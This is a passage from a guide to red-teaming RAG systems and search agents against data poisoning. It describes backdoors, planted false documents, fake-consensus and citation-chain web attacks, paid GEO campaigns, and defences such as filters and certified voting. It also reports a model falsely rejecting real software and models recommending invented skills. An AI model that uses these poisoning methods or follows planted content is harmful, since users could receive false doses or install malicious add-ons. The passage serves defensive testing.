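A system that answers from memory has no collection to search, so the attacker's text has to be in the training data. There are still two stages to test, because the developer has to collect the text and the model has to learn the false claim from it. Systems that use retrieval are also exposed to attacks through training data, because developers train the search software.

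Tran and colleagues describe one form of this attack, the training-time backdoor. The attacker trains the retriever or the generator to misbehave only when a certain trigger appears in the question or in a retrieved document. An ordinary accuracy test will probably miss a backdoor, because the system behaves normally without the trigger. Zou and colleagues consider attacks on training difficult when the operator uses a large company's model, since the attacker would have to corrupt that company's data. A hospital that further trains a small model on its own records has more reason to worry, especially if many people can add to them.

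The best control is a second model trained the same way on the same data, but without the planted text. The tester asks both models the target questions several times, with and without the suspected trigger, and compares how often each gives the attacker's dose. Few operators could afford to train a large model twice, but a hospital could repeat the extra training of a small one.

A simpler check, turning retrieval off, can at least locate the problem. If the assistant still gives the false dose, the error comes from the model. Deleting documents won't fix it, and the developer may have to retrain or replace the model.

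### Planning the test

The tester starts by listing everyone who can change the collection. For the hospital, this includes staff who edit guidelines, suppliers whose product sheets the system imports automatically, and anyone whose emails or feedback forms end up in the index. The tester should add the planted documents to a copy of the collection by the same routes, so that they go through the same checks, chunking and reranking as real ones. Using a copy keeps false doses away from staff.

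The threat model sets the number of false documents, which is up to three in the hospital's invented claim, so the tester should run the attack with one, two and three for each question. A sharp rise in the attack's success rate between one and two would suggest that the assistant gives the answer that most of its documents support. The tester should also record how many correct documents the search finds for each question, because three false documents against one correct document is a very different test from three against ten.

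For target questions, the tester should choose those where a wrong or missing answer would do the most harm, and ask each one in the words that staff use and in several rewordings. The tester also needs untargeted questions. In Zou and colleagues' main version of the attack, planted texts turned up for only 0.3% of 1,000 untargeted questions and changed none of the answers. A routine accuracy check on random questions would therefore miss the attack.

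### What to record

*Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026) measures whether the planted text is among the retrieved ones, how high it ranks, how often the system abstains, and how often it gives the attacker's answer or the correct one. A full record for each question might look like this:

| Stage | What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Before planting | The answer and the documents retrieved | Ordinary errors and existing abstentions |
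| Search | Which planted documents appear, their rank, and which honest ones they displace | Whether the attack reached the model |
| Reranking | Which planted documents remain | Whether protection depends on this step |
| Answer | Correct, attacker's answer, abstention or another wrong answer | What the user would receive |
| Planted documents removed | The new answer | Whether those documents caused the change |

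For the last stage, Dahal and Xiong removed the planted passages from the retrieved set without replacing them or reordering the rest. With five planted passages per question, the attacker's answer appeared in 96 of 100 responses on HotpotQA, but for 17 of those questions it had already appeared before the attack. In the other 79 cases the answer was new, and in 74 of them it disappeared when they removed the planted passages. The attack was still very effective, but the raw count overstated the planted text's effect.

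The researchers also tried each planted passage on its own. In all 96 cases, at least one passage was enough to reproduce the attacker's answer. Deleting only some of the planted documents might therefore not help a real operator.

Many studies count an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the response, even if the response mentions it only to reject it. One of the texts in *PoisonedRAG* set its claim in "an alternate universe", and GPT-4 repeated the claim but then named the real composer. For GPT-4 on Natural Questions, human reviewers put the success rate at 92%, compared with 97% by text matching. The gap was much larger in Dahal and Xiong's test with one planted passage on HotpotQA. The attacker's answer appeared in 60 responses, but a language model judged that only 35 endorsed it and was unsure about another nine.

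The opposite mistake is to count a response as correct because the right answer appears somewhere in it. A reply that gives a nurse two different doses, for example, should not count as correct. In Nie and colleagues' test of PoisonedRAG without chunking or reranking, GPT-4o's accuracy was 33% and the attack's success rate was 88%. These add up to 121%, so at least a fifth of the responses must have been counted both as correct and as successful attacks.

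A judge model avoids some of these errors, but its verdicts need checking too. In a sample of 95 responses, people agreed with 64 of the 69 definite verdicts from Dahal and Xiong's judge. The other 26 verdicts were uncertain. For drug doses, where a wrong verdict could hide a dangerous answer, a pharmacist should probably read every response with an uncertain verdict.

The tester also has to state which questions the success rate covers. *GuardRAG* (2026) divides the number of successful attacks by all the questions tested, whether or not the system retrieved the planted text. This measures the risk to users of the whole system. Dividing only by the questions where the system retrieved a planted text measures how often the attack succeeds once the model has that text. In the example with 200 questions, the first rate is 30% and the second is 75%.

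Finally, questions that share planted documents don't give independent results. Dahal and Xiong used the same planted documents for each group of ten questions, so they calculated their margins of error by group. If one false guideline changes the answers to ten questions about the same drug, the tester should be less confident in the result than if ten separate documents had each changed one answer.

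## Testing a system that answers from the open web

A hospital can test its assistant by planting false documents in a copy of its document collection, but nobody can copy the open web. Its pages change every day, a search engine selects which of them the agent reads, and a tester who publishes a false page may mislead real people. Some researchers therefore intercept the search results and alter them before they reach the agent, so that nothing false goes online. Others publish on real sites, but only about harmless things they have made up.

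Studies also differ in what they count. Suppose someone adds a comment to a Reddit thread praising a restaurant in Austin that doesn't exist, and a user then asks a search agent where to eat. Four things can happen:

- The search returns the thread, including the comment. This is exposure.
- The answer links to the thread as a source. This is a citation.
- The answer names the restaurant. This is a mention.
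- The answer recommends the restaurant. This is an endorsement.

An agent can cite the thread for some other comment and leave the restaurant out, or name the restaurant only to warn that it doesn't seem to exist. A 40% citation rate is therefore a very different result from a 40% endorsement rate.

### Endorsement when the planted page always arrives

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, measured whether models endorse a product or service that an attacker is promoting. Their test, SearchGEO, is named after generative engine optimization (GEO), the business of getting content into AI answers. They wrote 44 questions, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer technology, and gave the attacker something to promote for each. Thirteen models answered every question once with clean search results and once under each of six attacks, for a total of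 308 answers per model.

The researchers saved clean Google results in advance. In an attack, they replaced the top result, or the top three, with pages written by GPT-5.4 mini and reviewed by people. The agent's first search always returned these pages. Later searches for something unrelated returned clean results from the live web.

A judge model then decided whether the answer recommended the attacker's product. A recommendation with a caveat, such as advice to see a doctor first, still counted. The judge found one endorsement in the 572 clean runs, which was the judge's mistake, so ordinary errors don't inflate the results. The table gives the attack success rate in percent.

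| What the attacker plants | Average of 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text with an instruction to the model | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hidden text with false evidence | 2.4 | 18.2 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| A false search preview of a neutral page | 1.2 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| One page posing as an authority | 14.2 | 27.3 | 11.4 | 0.0 |
| Fake consensus | 24.8 | 72.7 | 9.1 | 2.3 |
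| Citation chain | 37.2 | 65.9 | 31.8 | 2.3 |
| All six attacks | 13.4 | 31.4 | 9.1 | 0.8 |

Fake consensus uses three pages that seem independent, such as an institution's report, a news story and a forum thread. All three recommend the same product without mentioning each other. In a citation chain, a supposed authority makes the claim, a review cites the authority, and a forum post cites both.

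Claude Sonnet 4.6 isn't in the table because none of the 264 attacks on it succeeded, although that doesn't prove the true success rate is zero. It often flagged the planted pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the remaining results. GPT-5.4 mini seems to have resisted differently. It averaged only 1.4 searches per question, and the researchers suspect it relied more on what it had memorised. Searching more didn't guarantee safety, since DeepSeek V4 Pro searched most, at 4.9 times per question, and still endorsed the attacker's product in 9.1% of cases.

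The overall rates make several models look safer than they are. They average six attacks, three of which hardly ever worked, but an attacker would choose the one that works best. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate is 31.8% under the attack that works best against it. Gemini 3.5 Flash did better than Gemini 3 Flash overall (25.8%), but it is the weakest of the thirteen models by this measure, because citation chains succeeded on 75.0% of its questions.

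False evidence in hidden text can work more often than hidden instructions. When the researchers tested Gemini 3 Flash with both hidden in the same places on the same pages, the instruction worked on 2.3% of questions and the false evidence on 18.2%. A tester who checks only whether a system obeys hidden instructions would miss most of this model's weakness to hidden text.

An earlier test, *SafeSearch* (2025), found much higher rates. It added a single unreliable page to real search results in 300 cases, and the highest attack success rate among the 17 models tested was 90.5%. It covered a wider range of risks than product recommendations, so the lower rates in SearchGEO aren't good evidence that models have improved.

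### Several sources, or one source repeated

To find out what made fake consensus effective, Chen and colleagues varied the number of planted pages in tests on Gemini 3 Flash. The attack succeeded on 39% of questions with one page, 55% with two pages from different sources, and 77% with three. But when they repeated one authority's page two or three times, the success rate stayed about the same. The position of the planted pages in the results made no significant difference either.

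Counting sources makes sense when they are independent, because three reviewers who each tested a product are better evidence than one. The model had no way to tell from the text that one attacker had written all three pages, and a human reader might not have noticed either. The researchers didn't test people, so it is unclear how much of the 77% is a failure of reading.

The result also affects test design, because a system that resists three planted copies of one page might still fail against three differently written ones.

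### Failed attacks that still changed the answer

An answer can move toward the attacker's claim without endorsing it. Chen and colleagues had the judge score each answer from 0, meaning that it matched the reference answer, to 1, meaning that the attacker's claim had replaced it. An answer that offered the attacker's product as one option among several, with reservations, scored about 0.5. They then calculated

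Shift = score under attack − score with clean results

A shift of at least 0.3 in a failed attack counted as a "silent shift". Of the 359 citation-chain attacks that failed, 54 (15.0%) produced one. Including the 213 attacks that succeeded, citation chains noticeably changed about 47% of the answers, while their success rate was 37%.

Some of these shifts are probably ordinary variation, because each score compares just two answers. Hidden instructions almost never worked, yet 2.5% of the failed attempts showed a silent shift, which gives a rough estimate of how often one appears by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was only slightly higher, at 3.0% (8 of 264 cases). Claude Haiku 4.5's rate was 9.1%, so there is more reason for concern about that model.

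Asking the models to check their own work would not have caught many of the successful attacks. When an attack succeeded on the consumer technology questions, the models rated the credibility of their own answers at 0.61 out of 1 on average, while a separate judge that didn't know about the attack rated the same answers at 0.30.

### Warnings, and a model that rejected real software

Chen and colleagues also gave three of the weaker models a warning to rank sources by reliability, accept a claim only if two or three independent sources supported it, and treat all web text as potentially hostile. They separately ran the models inside OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, with nearly its standard setup. The table gives success rates in percent over all six attacks.

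| Model | No defense | Warning | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4 | 24.6 | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1 | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4 | 6.1 | 13.6 |

The warning helped all three models, but not against every attack. On Gemini 3 Flash, it cut the success rate of fake consensus from 72.7% to 54.5%, but the rate for citation chains barely changed, going from 65.9% to 68.2%, a difference of one question. Telling a model to look for three sources may not help much when the attacker supplies three.

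OpenClaw made two of the models safer and Gemini 3 Flash slightly less safe. The decline came from the single page posing as an authority, whose success rate on that model rose from 27.3% to 59.1%. The researchers don't know which part of OpenClaw caused this. An operator should test the finished product, because a result for the bare model may not apply to it.

In a side test, a wrong recommendation could lead directly to a harmful action. Users asked which "skill" (an add-on that gives an AI agent a new ability) to install in OpenClaw for tasks such as payroll. When shown fake consensus for an invented skill, GPT-5.4 mini recommended it and supplied the installation command in all ten cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in all ten.

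With clean search results, however, Claude also gave no useful answer in any of the ten cases. In eight, it denied that OpenClaw, or a way to add skills to it, existed. These were false rejections, because the software is real. GPT-5.4 mini answered all ten clean questions sensibly. The problem was fairly specific to OpenClaw, since Claude made no false rejections in small checks on another agent and on ordinary developer tools.

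The fake-consensus attack also worked on the GPT models with two other products. Across 18 cases, including six of the OpenClaw ones, GPT-5.4 mini accepted 17 invented skills, the larger GPT-5.5 accepted 16, and Claude accepted none. GPT-5.4 mini had been one of the most resistant models in the main test, at 0.8%. If it relied on memory there, that would explain the contrast, because a model's training data covers well-known password managers but probably contains little about add-ons for new software.

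All of these rates assume that the search returns the planted pages. SearchGEO takes what *PoisonedRAG* calls the retrieval condition as met and tests only the generation condition. Getting three pages to the top of Google's results for a question about diabetes supplements might be difficult, and in the test the planted pages also displaced up to three legitimate ones. The 72.7% for Gemini 3 Flash is the attack's success rate once the results have been changed in this way.

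### Adding a sentence to a page that agents already read

An attacker may not need to get a new page into the results if anyone can add text to a page that is already there. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026), a Cornell Tech study, looked at such pages, including Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles. It tested deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with sources.

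In one test, three open-source agents, Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink, were given 176 questions on 11 topics, including restaurants, antivirus software and how to cancel an internet contract. Between 17% and 23% of the pages they retrieved came from sites where users write the content. The agents also kept retrieving the same pages. For example, OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 versions of a question comparing two vacuum cleaners. An attacker who finds such a page doesn't need to know how the next user will word the question.

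The researchers' software monitored each agent's searches. When a chosen page appeared in the results on its own, the software added about 13 words to the search engine's short preview of it, without the researchers posting anything online. The added words promoted something invented, such as a restaurant or a dating app. If the page didn't appear, the attack had no effect, so the test simulates retrieval more realistically than SearchGEO does. However, all three agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024.

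The table gives the results in percent when the researchers altered one page per topic.

| Outcome | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent retrieved the altered page (exposure) | 60.6 | 76.2 | 57.4 |
| The report cited the page | 60.6 | 55.2 | 34.4 |
| The report named the invented thing (mention) | 30.7 | 37.1 | 21.7 |
| The report named it, counting only runs with exposure | 50.6 | 48.6 | 37.8 |

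Co-STORM stores every search preview it receives as a source, so it cited the altered page every time the page was retrieved. Its citation rate is therefore a poor measure of how much the added words influenced the report. About half of the reports that cited the page didn't name the invented thing.

### Exposure times mention

Reports mentioned an invented name only after exposure, so the overall rate is the exposure rate times the mention rate after exposure, as with a document collection. For Co-STORM, this is 60.6% × 50.6% = 30.7%.

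The study's abstract mixes up these rates. It gives 38% to 51% as the share of reports in which agents cited the attacker's content, but those figures match the mention rate after exposure, in the last row of the table. Of all reports, 34% to 61% cited the page and 22% to 37% named the invented thing.

The abstract also gives citation rates of 30% to 53% for poisoning an entire subreddit, one of Reddit's topic forums. These figures match the mention rates after exposure in a different test, in which the researchers altered three pages per topic and the agents read whole threads instead of previews. Across all runs of that test, 18% to 31% of reports named the invented thing. In the test that covered a whole subreddit, in which the agents read previews, the overall rate was 20% to 51%.

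The results of the whole-thread test are still worrying. The added text was about 130 words and made up at most 4% of what the agents retrieved, but they mentioned the invented thing in 30% to 53% of the runs where they retrieved it. Adding more genuine text around the false passage reduced its effect only a little.

The outcome also depended on the topic. After exposure to one altered preview, STORM always named an invented roadside-assistance company but never an invented cryptocurrency. No agent retrieved an altered page for the questions about weight-loss supplements, perhaps because most search results came from health authorities and similar sites.

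Zhang and colleagues later ran a test on supplements, because moderators of Reddit forums on the subject had reported real attempts to plant such content. They took 460 questions from similar forums, mostly about compounds with little evidence behind them. Co-STORM retrieved the altered text for 99 of the questions (21.5%), a smaller share than in the main test. Of those 99 reports, 46 named the invented compound. This 46.5% mention rate after exposure was close to the main test's 50.6%, but the overall rate was only 10% because exposure was lower.

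The researchers describe that 10% as reports recommending a fake compound, but the test only searched the reports for the compound's name. In the example they print, the report says that some users had switched to the compound and got better results. A reader might well take that as a recommendation, though Chen and colleagues' judge might not have counted it as one.

### Filters that missed the added text

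Zhang and colleagues tried defenses at three points. One was to block eight sites with user-written content, which stops this attack on those sites but also discards honest advice. With the sites blocked, Co-STORM used 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, and its reports' average quality score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers conclude that blocking makes reports worse and argue that their scores can't measure the loss of first-hand experience. They may be right, but the drop they measured is tiny.

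They also tried filters for unnatural text, which can catch attacks that use garbled strings of words. Here the planted text was more fluent than ordinary comments, so such a filter would have removed honest users' comments first. They estimated the cost of having a language model screen every page, but not how many attacks it would catch.

Finally, they compared the attacked reports with clean reports on the same questions. These pairs were more alike than pairs of clean reports on the same topic usually were, because the attack changed only a small part of the text. The clean pairs answered differently worded questions, though, so two clean reports on the same question would have been a better control. Still, a filter that judges a report as a whole will probably miss one invented name in it.

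The study tested only open-source agents because outsiders can't intercept a commercial product's searches. For commercial products, the researchers could only count the sources cited. Gemini Deep Research took 12.1% of its citations from sites with user-written content, and OpenAI Deep Research took 0.4%. The lower figure suggests that OpenAI's product is less exposed to attacks through such sites, though a page can influence a report that doesn't cite it.

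### Publishing on the live web

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a study from Fudan University, tested commercial products by publishing real posts and measuring citations and mentions. Each post contained markers, which were invented phrases or numbers found nowhere else, so a marker in an answer showed that the post's content had reached it.

The researchers first asked ten AI search products 120 questions and collected 17,211 citations. These often went to the same few sites. The 20 most-cited sites accounted for 20.5% of DeepSeek's citations and 70.8% of those from Wenxin, an assistant made by the Chinese search company Baidu. The researchers then tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing platforms connected to frequently cited sites. They rated the barriers to doing both as low or medium on 15 of the platforms.

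In April 2026 they published 27 articles, covering three topics with one article per topic on each of nine platforms, and questioned all ten products daily for a week. The products cited the articles in 17.5% of 1,004 answers, and markers appeared in 7.5%. Results varied widely by topic. The last two columns of the table count only answers from the day a product first cited an article on that topic.

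| Topic | Products that cited it | Answers citing an article | Answers containing a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| An invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| An opinion on a much-discussed subject | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

As in the Cornell Tech study, the conditional figures are much higher than the overall ones because they exclude products that never cited an article and the days before the other products first cited one. Citations also did not always come with mentions. After Perplexity first cited an article about the invented concept, it cited one in 37.1% of its answers, but none of those answers contained a marker.

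The researchers repeated the test with ten more invented topics, and nine of them produced at least one citation or marker. The system picked up posts on often-cited sites much sooner than similar posts elsewhere. In the closest of five comparisons, it took 20 posts on a rarely cited site to produce the first sign of the effect that a single post had on an often-cited one.

Citations also rose with the number of articles posted, from 24 with one article to 128 with 20. On the live web, each extra article is another chance of being found. Repeating a source made no difference in SearchGEO, but there the search always returned the planted page, so extra copies could affect only how the model responded to it. The 20 articles were also about a different invented topic from the single one, so the increase in citations may not be entirely due to the number of articles.

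Deleting the articles didn't immediately undo their effect. The researchers removed them all after 11 days, but Doubao, an assistant from TikTok's owner ByteDance, still cited the invented concept on days 12 to 15. An operator who gets a false page taken down should keep asking the system the affected question until the answer changes.

### Why an empty topic is the easiest case

The result for eight of the ten products concerns a concept that had no other pages about it. This helps an attacker because the search engine has no better page to rank above the planted one, and nothing in the search results or the model's own knowledge contradicts it. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026) describes an attack that exploits this. The attacker puts a made-up term in a shop listing to prompt the agent to search for it, and the only pages to find are the attacker's.

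The opposite happened in Zhang, Xin and colleagues' test of document collections, where PoisonedRAG rarely worked once the collection held many correct documents. The opinion topic in the Fudan study, which already had many pages about it, did worst. The invented product had no pages of its own either, but questions about what to buy probably also bring up real products. Liu and colleagues point out that their topics differed in several ways, so the study can't show how much of the gap is due to competition.

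It is also unclear how much of a failure it is to cite the only available page, since a careful person would find nothing else either. The best answer would probably be that only a few recent posts mention the subject and no established source does. The result doesn't show that the same posts could change an answer about the president of Peru or the dose of a common drug.

Some real questions have almost no sources, such as questions about a product launched last week, a small local company or a fresh rumor. A tester should include some of these and report the results separately from those for questions on well-covered subjects.

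### Paid optimization

*Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* showed that sellers can use web text to make a model promote their products and discredit competing ones. It describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each seller gains by manipulating the model, but everyone is worse off when they all do it.

Liu and colleagues found 13 companies that sell this as a service, called generative engine optimization. Those serving the English-language market advertised prices from $29 to $2,500 a month. The researchers paid one Chinese provider $14 to promote an invented research technique. Within 28 minutes, the provider had delivered 13 public posts on five platforms. An hour later, Doubao cited one of them in an answer that contained the markers. This was a single purchase on a topic with no competing content, so it shows that such a service can work but not how often.

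In *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a network of this kind. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company, then traced the names of other clients that appeared on the accounts that published the articles. They identified 1,985 accounts on three Chinese platforms, with an estimated 466,357 promotional articles. On one platform the median account had nine followers, so people were evidently not the main audience. Most of the articles promoted ordinary goods and services, but some covered health products, private hospitals and stock advice.

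The researchers ordered two of the paid articles themselves and inferred the rest from patterns such as shared titles and posts about the same client on the same day. Their method was good at recognizing accounts in the network, but in a small check it also wrongly matched five of the seven unconnected accounts it was tested on. The totals are therefore approximate.

In October 2026 they asked nine assistants the kinds of question that the articles targeted. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the 1,580 pages that the assistants cited in answer to nine questions about products and services. Counting every page that names the client raises the share to 20%, but some of those pages are genuine coverage. Wenxin had the highest share of citations to pages written by the network's accounts, at 18%, and most of those pages were on a publishing platform that Baidu owns.

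A second set of questions covered 14 clients with long campaigns. Eight assistants named the client in 52% of answers, compared with 68% for a leading brand in the same category. The 52% figure doesn't show that the articles worked, because some clients are well known anyway. Clients with more articles weren't named more often. In the first set, assistants named the client in 59% of answers that cited a page naming it and in 15% of the others, though the citations may not have caused the difference.

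One client, a bicycle maker, provides an example of fake consensus outside the laboratory. Since June 2024, 188 accounts had published 1,185 articles naming the brand, many of them ranking it "king" among its rivals. Wenxin repeated this ranking in two of three runs. One page it cited, an article on a seemingly separate car website, shared a long passage with an article from the network. Google's AI Overviews, by contrast, named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

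### Getting a figure for a current product

None of these four studies ran a controlled attack on the strongest models now available. The models in SearchGEO date from spring 2026 or earlier, and the Fudan experiments ended that spring. Tang and colleagues tested several assistants as users saw them in October, but the ChatGPT and Gemini interfaces they used ran GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A newer benchmark, *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026), compares clean and poisoned versions of the web while keeping the question, the invented brand and the false claim the same. That design would be suitable for repeating the tests on current models.

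The published figures can't be combined to fill the gap because they measure different attacks. Co-STORM's exposure of 60.6% is for a sentence added to a popular thread, while Gemini 3 Flash's endorsement rate of 72.7% is for three new pages at the top of the search results. Multiplying the two gives 44%, which does not describe any real attack.

The operator of a search agent can measure both its exposure to false text and its response to that text by testing the product itself. To estimate exposure, the operator can ask the test questions repeatedly over several days, without any attack, and record which of the retrieved pages strangers can edit. The operator can then intercept the search results, add false text to those pages before the agent reads them, and count citations, mentions and endorsements separately. One set of runs should use several differently written sources, and another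 should ask about real but little-known products to check whether the agent wrongly rejects them.

An outsider can't intercept a commercial product's searches, so they have to publish something to test it. Liu and colleagues kept to harmless topics and avoided health, finance and politics. They deleted the posts they controlled and reported their findings to all ten companies. They had also paid a provider to publish 13 posts from its own accounts, and could only ask for those to be removed.

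## Adding a defence and testing it again

Once a tester has measured how often attacks succeed, the operator can add a defence and repeat the same tests to see whether it stops the attacks that worked before. The system then needs two more tests. In one, the attacker knows about the defence and tries to get around it. The other involves no attack, because a defence can make ordinary answers worse.

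Developers can train the model on examples of attacks, filter out suspicious documents before the model reads them, or have the model answer from each document separately and then combine the answers.

### Training on attack examples

In *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, Wang and Bansal (2018) showed why adding misleading sentences like Jia and Liang's to the training data helped less than it seemed to. They trained three versions of a now long-obsolete reading-comprehension model: one on ordinary SQuAD data, one on data that included 20% AddSent examples, and one on data with the same share of more varied examples. They then varied the misleading sentence's position in the test passages and its false answer. The table gives the F1 scores.

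| Training data | No attack | Sentence at the end (AddSent) | At the start | In a random place | At the start, new false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| With AddSent examples | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| With varied examples | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

Training on AddSent examples nearly doubled the score on AddSent, but much of the gain disappeared when the added sentence moved to the start. AddSent always puts its sentence last and takes its false answers from a short list, so the model could learn to ignore the last sentence and those answers without getting much better at telling relevant text from irrelevant text. The varied examples removed both shortcuts.

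The adversarial training examples lowered the score without an attack by 1.2 points. Wang and Bansal recovered most of that by also marking which words in the passage and question were synonyms or opposites. But every test in the table is a version of one attack, so the results don't show how the model would handle an altered question or a false sentence that actually answers the question. A test of this kind of defence should include at least one type of attack that the training data left out.

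### Filtering suspicious documents

Bin Munir and colleagues built TRIS, a filter that sits between the search and the language model and has three checks. The first groups the retrieved documents by meaning and keeps the largest group. The second looks for surface patterns typical of PoisonedRAG's texts. The third prompts a language model to answer from its training alone and drops documents that strongly contradict that answer, unless they show signs of a genuine update. Because the third check is slow, the standard setup uses it only when the first two disagree.

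The table gives results in percent for PoisonedRAG with 50 retrieved documents per question.

| | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success without the filter | 67 | 87 | 64 |
| Attack success with the filter | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Accuracy with no attack and no filter | 76 | 74 | 82 |
| Accuracy under attack without the filter | 33 | 13 | 32 |
| Accuracy under attack with the filter | 74 | 58 | 76 |

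Most of the protection came from the second check. On Natural Questions, it cut the attack success rate to 4% by itself, while the first check alone left it at 33% and the third alone at 68%. With all three running on every question, the rate was 9%, compared with 3% for the first two together, because the third check sometimes discarded legitimate documents. Anyone who combines defences therefore has to test the combination.

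The filter also needs enough documents to compare. When the system retrieved only five per question, the attack succeeded on 85% to 93% of questions despite the filter. *GuardRAG* has a similar limit. It looks for groups of documents that seem coordinated, and a few planted documents may not form a recognizable group. It can also mistake legitimate documents that agree with each other for a coordinated attack.

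Surface patterns are easy for an attacker to change. Bin Munir and colleagues tested an attacker who knew how TRIS worked and reworded the planted texts. The search still found these texts almost every time. The reworded attack succeeded on 45% of Natural Questions without a filter and 32% with the first two checks, a reduction of 13 points, compared with 64 before the rewording. Turning on the third check lowered the rate to 15% and raised accuracy from 43% to 61%, but added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

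Other filters have the same weakness. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, removed one surface feature, unrelated to the false claims, from the texts released with PoisonedRAG. The search still found 93% of the texts. RAGuard, a published filter that they rebuilt for the test, missed 19% of the planted texts with the feature and 76% without it. At least eight of the 21 published defence evaluations in their survey used attack texts with this feature, so good results in those evaluations may not mean that the defences recognize false content.

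A filter can also fail at its chosen threshold even when its scores usually separate planted documents from honest ones. Kumar and Sahaym tested their own detector on planted medical texts whose length they had changed. Given one planted and one honest document picked at random, it scored the planted one as more suspicious about 95% of the time. But at the threshold they had set beforehand, it missed 98.6% of the planted documents. With a threshold that removed 5% of honest documents, it would have missed 32% of the planted ones. A tester should therefore count what the filter removes at the threshold the operator will use.

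### Answering from each document separately

A filter has to recognize a planted document. RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced, instead limits how much any one document can affect the answer. It works like this:

1. The system retrieves documents as usual, ten per question in the main tests.
2. The language model answers the question from each document on its own, or says that it doesn't know.
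3. Software extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. A keyword counts only once per answer, so a document gains nothing by repeating it.
4. The software discards rare keywords. If all ten documents produce an answer, a keyword has to appear in at least two.
5. The model writes the final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing the documents again.

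For multiple-choice questions, a simple vote replaces the last three steps. Another version of RobustRAG adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word based on each document.

### Deriving the certificate for a vote

Suppose ten documents produce seven votes for the right answer, two for a wrong one and one abstention. An attacker then replaces *r* of the documents. The model reads each document alone and its output involves no randomness, so the other votes stay the same. At worst, every replaced document had voted for the right answer and now votes for the runner-up. The right answer then has 7 − *r* votes and the runner-up has 2 + *r*. The right answer still wins if

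7 − *r* > 2 + *r*

With two replaced documents, the vote is 5 to 4 and the result stands. With three, it is 4 to 5 and the attacker wins. In general, if the winner has *a* votes and the runner-up has *b*, the certificate covers *r* replaced documents when

*a* − *b* > 2*r*

No other answer can do better than the runner-up, because none starts with more votes. The proof doesn't depend on what the planted documents contain, so it also holds against an attacker who knows exactly how the defence works.

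Xiang and colleagues mainly consider an attacker who can add documents but can't change existing ones. Each added document pushes the lowest-ranked original one out of the top ten. The right answer is safe only if its lead among the remaining original documents is larger than the number of added documents. Suppose the attacker adds three. If the three displaced documents all voted for the right answer, it leads by only 4 to 2, which isn't enough. If they were instead the two wrong votes and the abstention, it leads by 7 to 0 and is safe.

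The calculation takes longer with keywords. Some keywords are certain to pass the threshold and some can't reach it, but the attacker can decide whether the rest pass. Xiang and colleagues generate a final answer for every combination of these remaining keywords and certify the question only if all the answers are correct. If there are too many combinations to try, they count the question as uncertified.

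The rule for replaced documents also works in reverse. If the vote is 7 to 2 and an attacker replaced at most two documents, the original ten would have produced the same winner. That winner may still be wrong, for example if most of the genuine documents are out of date.

### Certified and measured accuracy

The table gives results in percent for RobustRAG with keywords on Mistral-7B, a small model that is now obsolete. The attacker could add one document to the ten. RealtimeQA is a set of questions about recent news.

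| Questions | No attack | Certified | Under PoisonedRAG | Under PoisonedRAG, no defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA | 71 | 38 | 72 | 16 |
| Natural Questions | 61 | 26 | 64 | 41 |

No single added document, whatever its content, can push accuracy on these RealtimeQA questions below 38%. The measured accuracy of 72% applies only to one published attack. Accuracy was slightly higher under attack than without it, but each set had only 100 questions, and a difference of one to three questions is probably due to chance.

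Certificates are easier to obtain when the possible answers are fixed. On a multiple-choice version of RealtimeQA, the same model scored 81% without an attack and had certificates for 71%.

### When the guarantee lapses

When five of the ten documents were malicious, certified accuracy fell to zero. The guarantee can fail with far fewer malicious documents, because only documents that contain the answer vote for it. If the hospital's correct dose appears in one guideline and the other nine retrieved documents don't mention it, the vote is 1 to 0. A single planted document can then tie the vote, or win it by replacing the guideline. On the open web, an attacker who publishes several pages may gain a vote with each.

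The method also has trouble when an answer depends on several documents. For example, one document might name the drug a ward uses and another might give that drug's dose, so a question about the ward's dose needs both. Many HotpotQA questions are like this. Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *RAGSentinel* that, without an attack, RobustRAG lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on HotpotQA from 73% to 57%. Accuracy fell by only seven points on Natural Questions and rose by five on MS MARCO.

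An operator can let the model read documents in small groups, but then one planted document can corrupt the answer from its whole group. Ten documents in groups of three produce only four votes. Xiang and colleagues also suggest splitting a question into parts that single documents can answer.

RobustRAG's results depend heavily on its settings. Bin Munir and colleagues first measured an accuracy of 5% under the PoisonedRAG attack on HotpotQA. With a different keyword threshold, accuracy was 67% on 30 questions. The original setting gave 53% in that smaller test, and they couldn't explain why this was so much higher than 5%. Comparing a new defence with a badly tuned older one can make the new defence look much better than it is.

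### What PRA-RAG and RAGSentinel add

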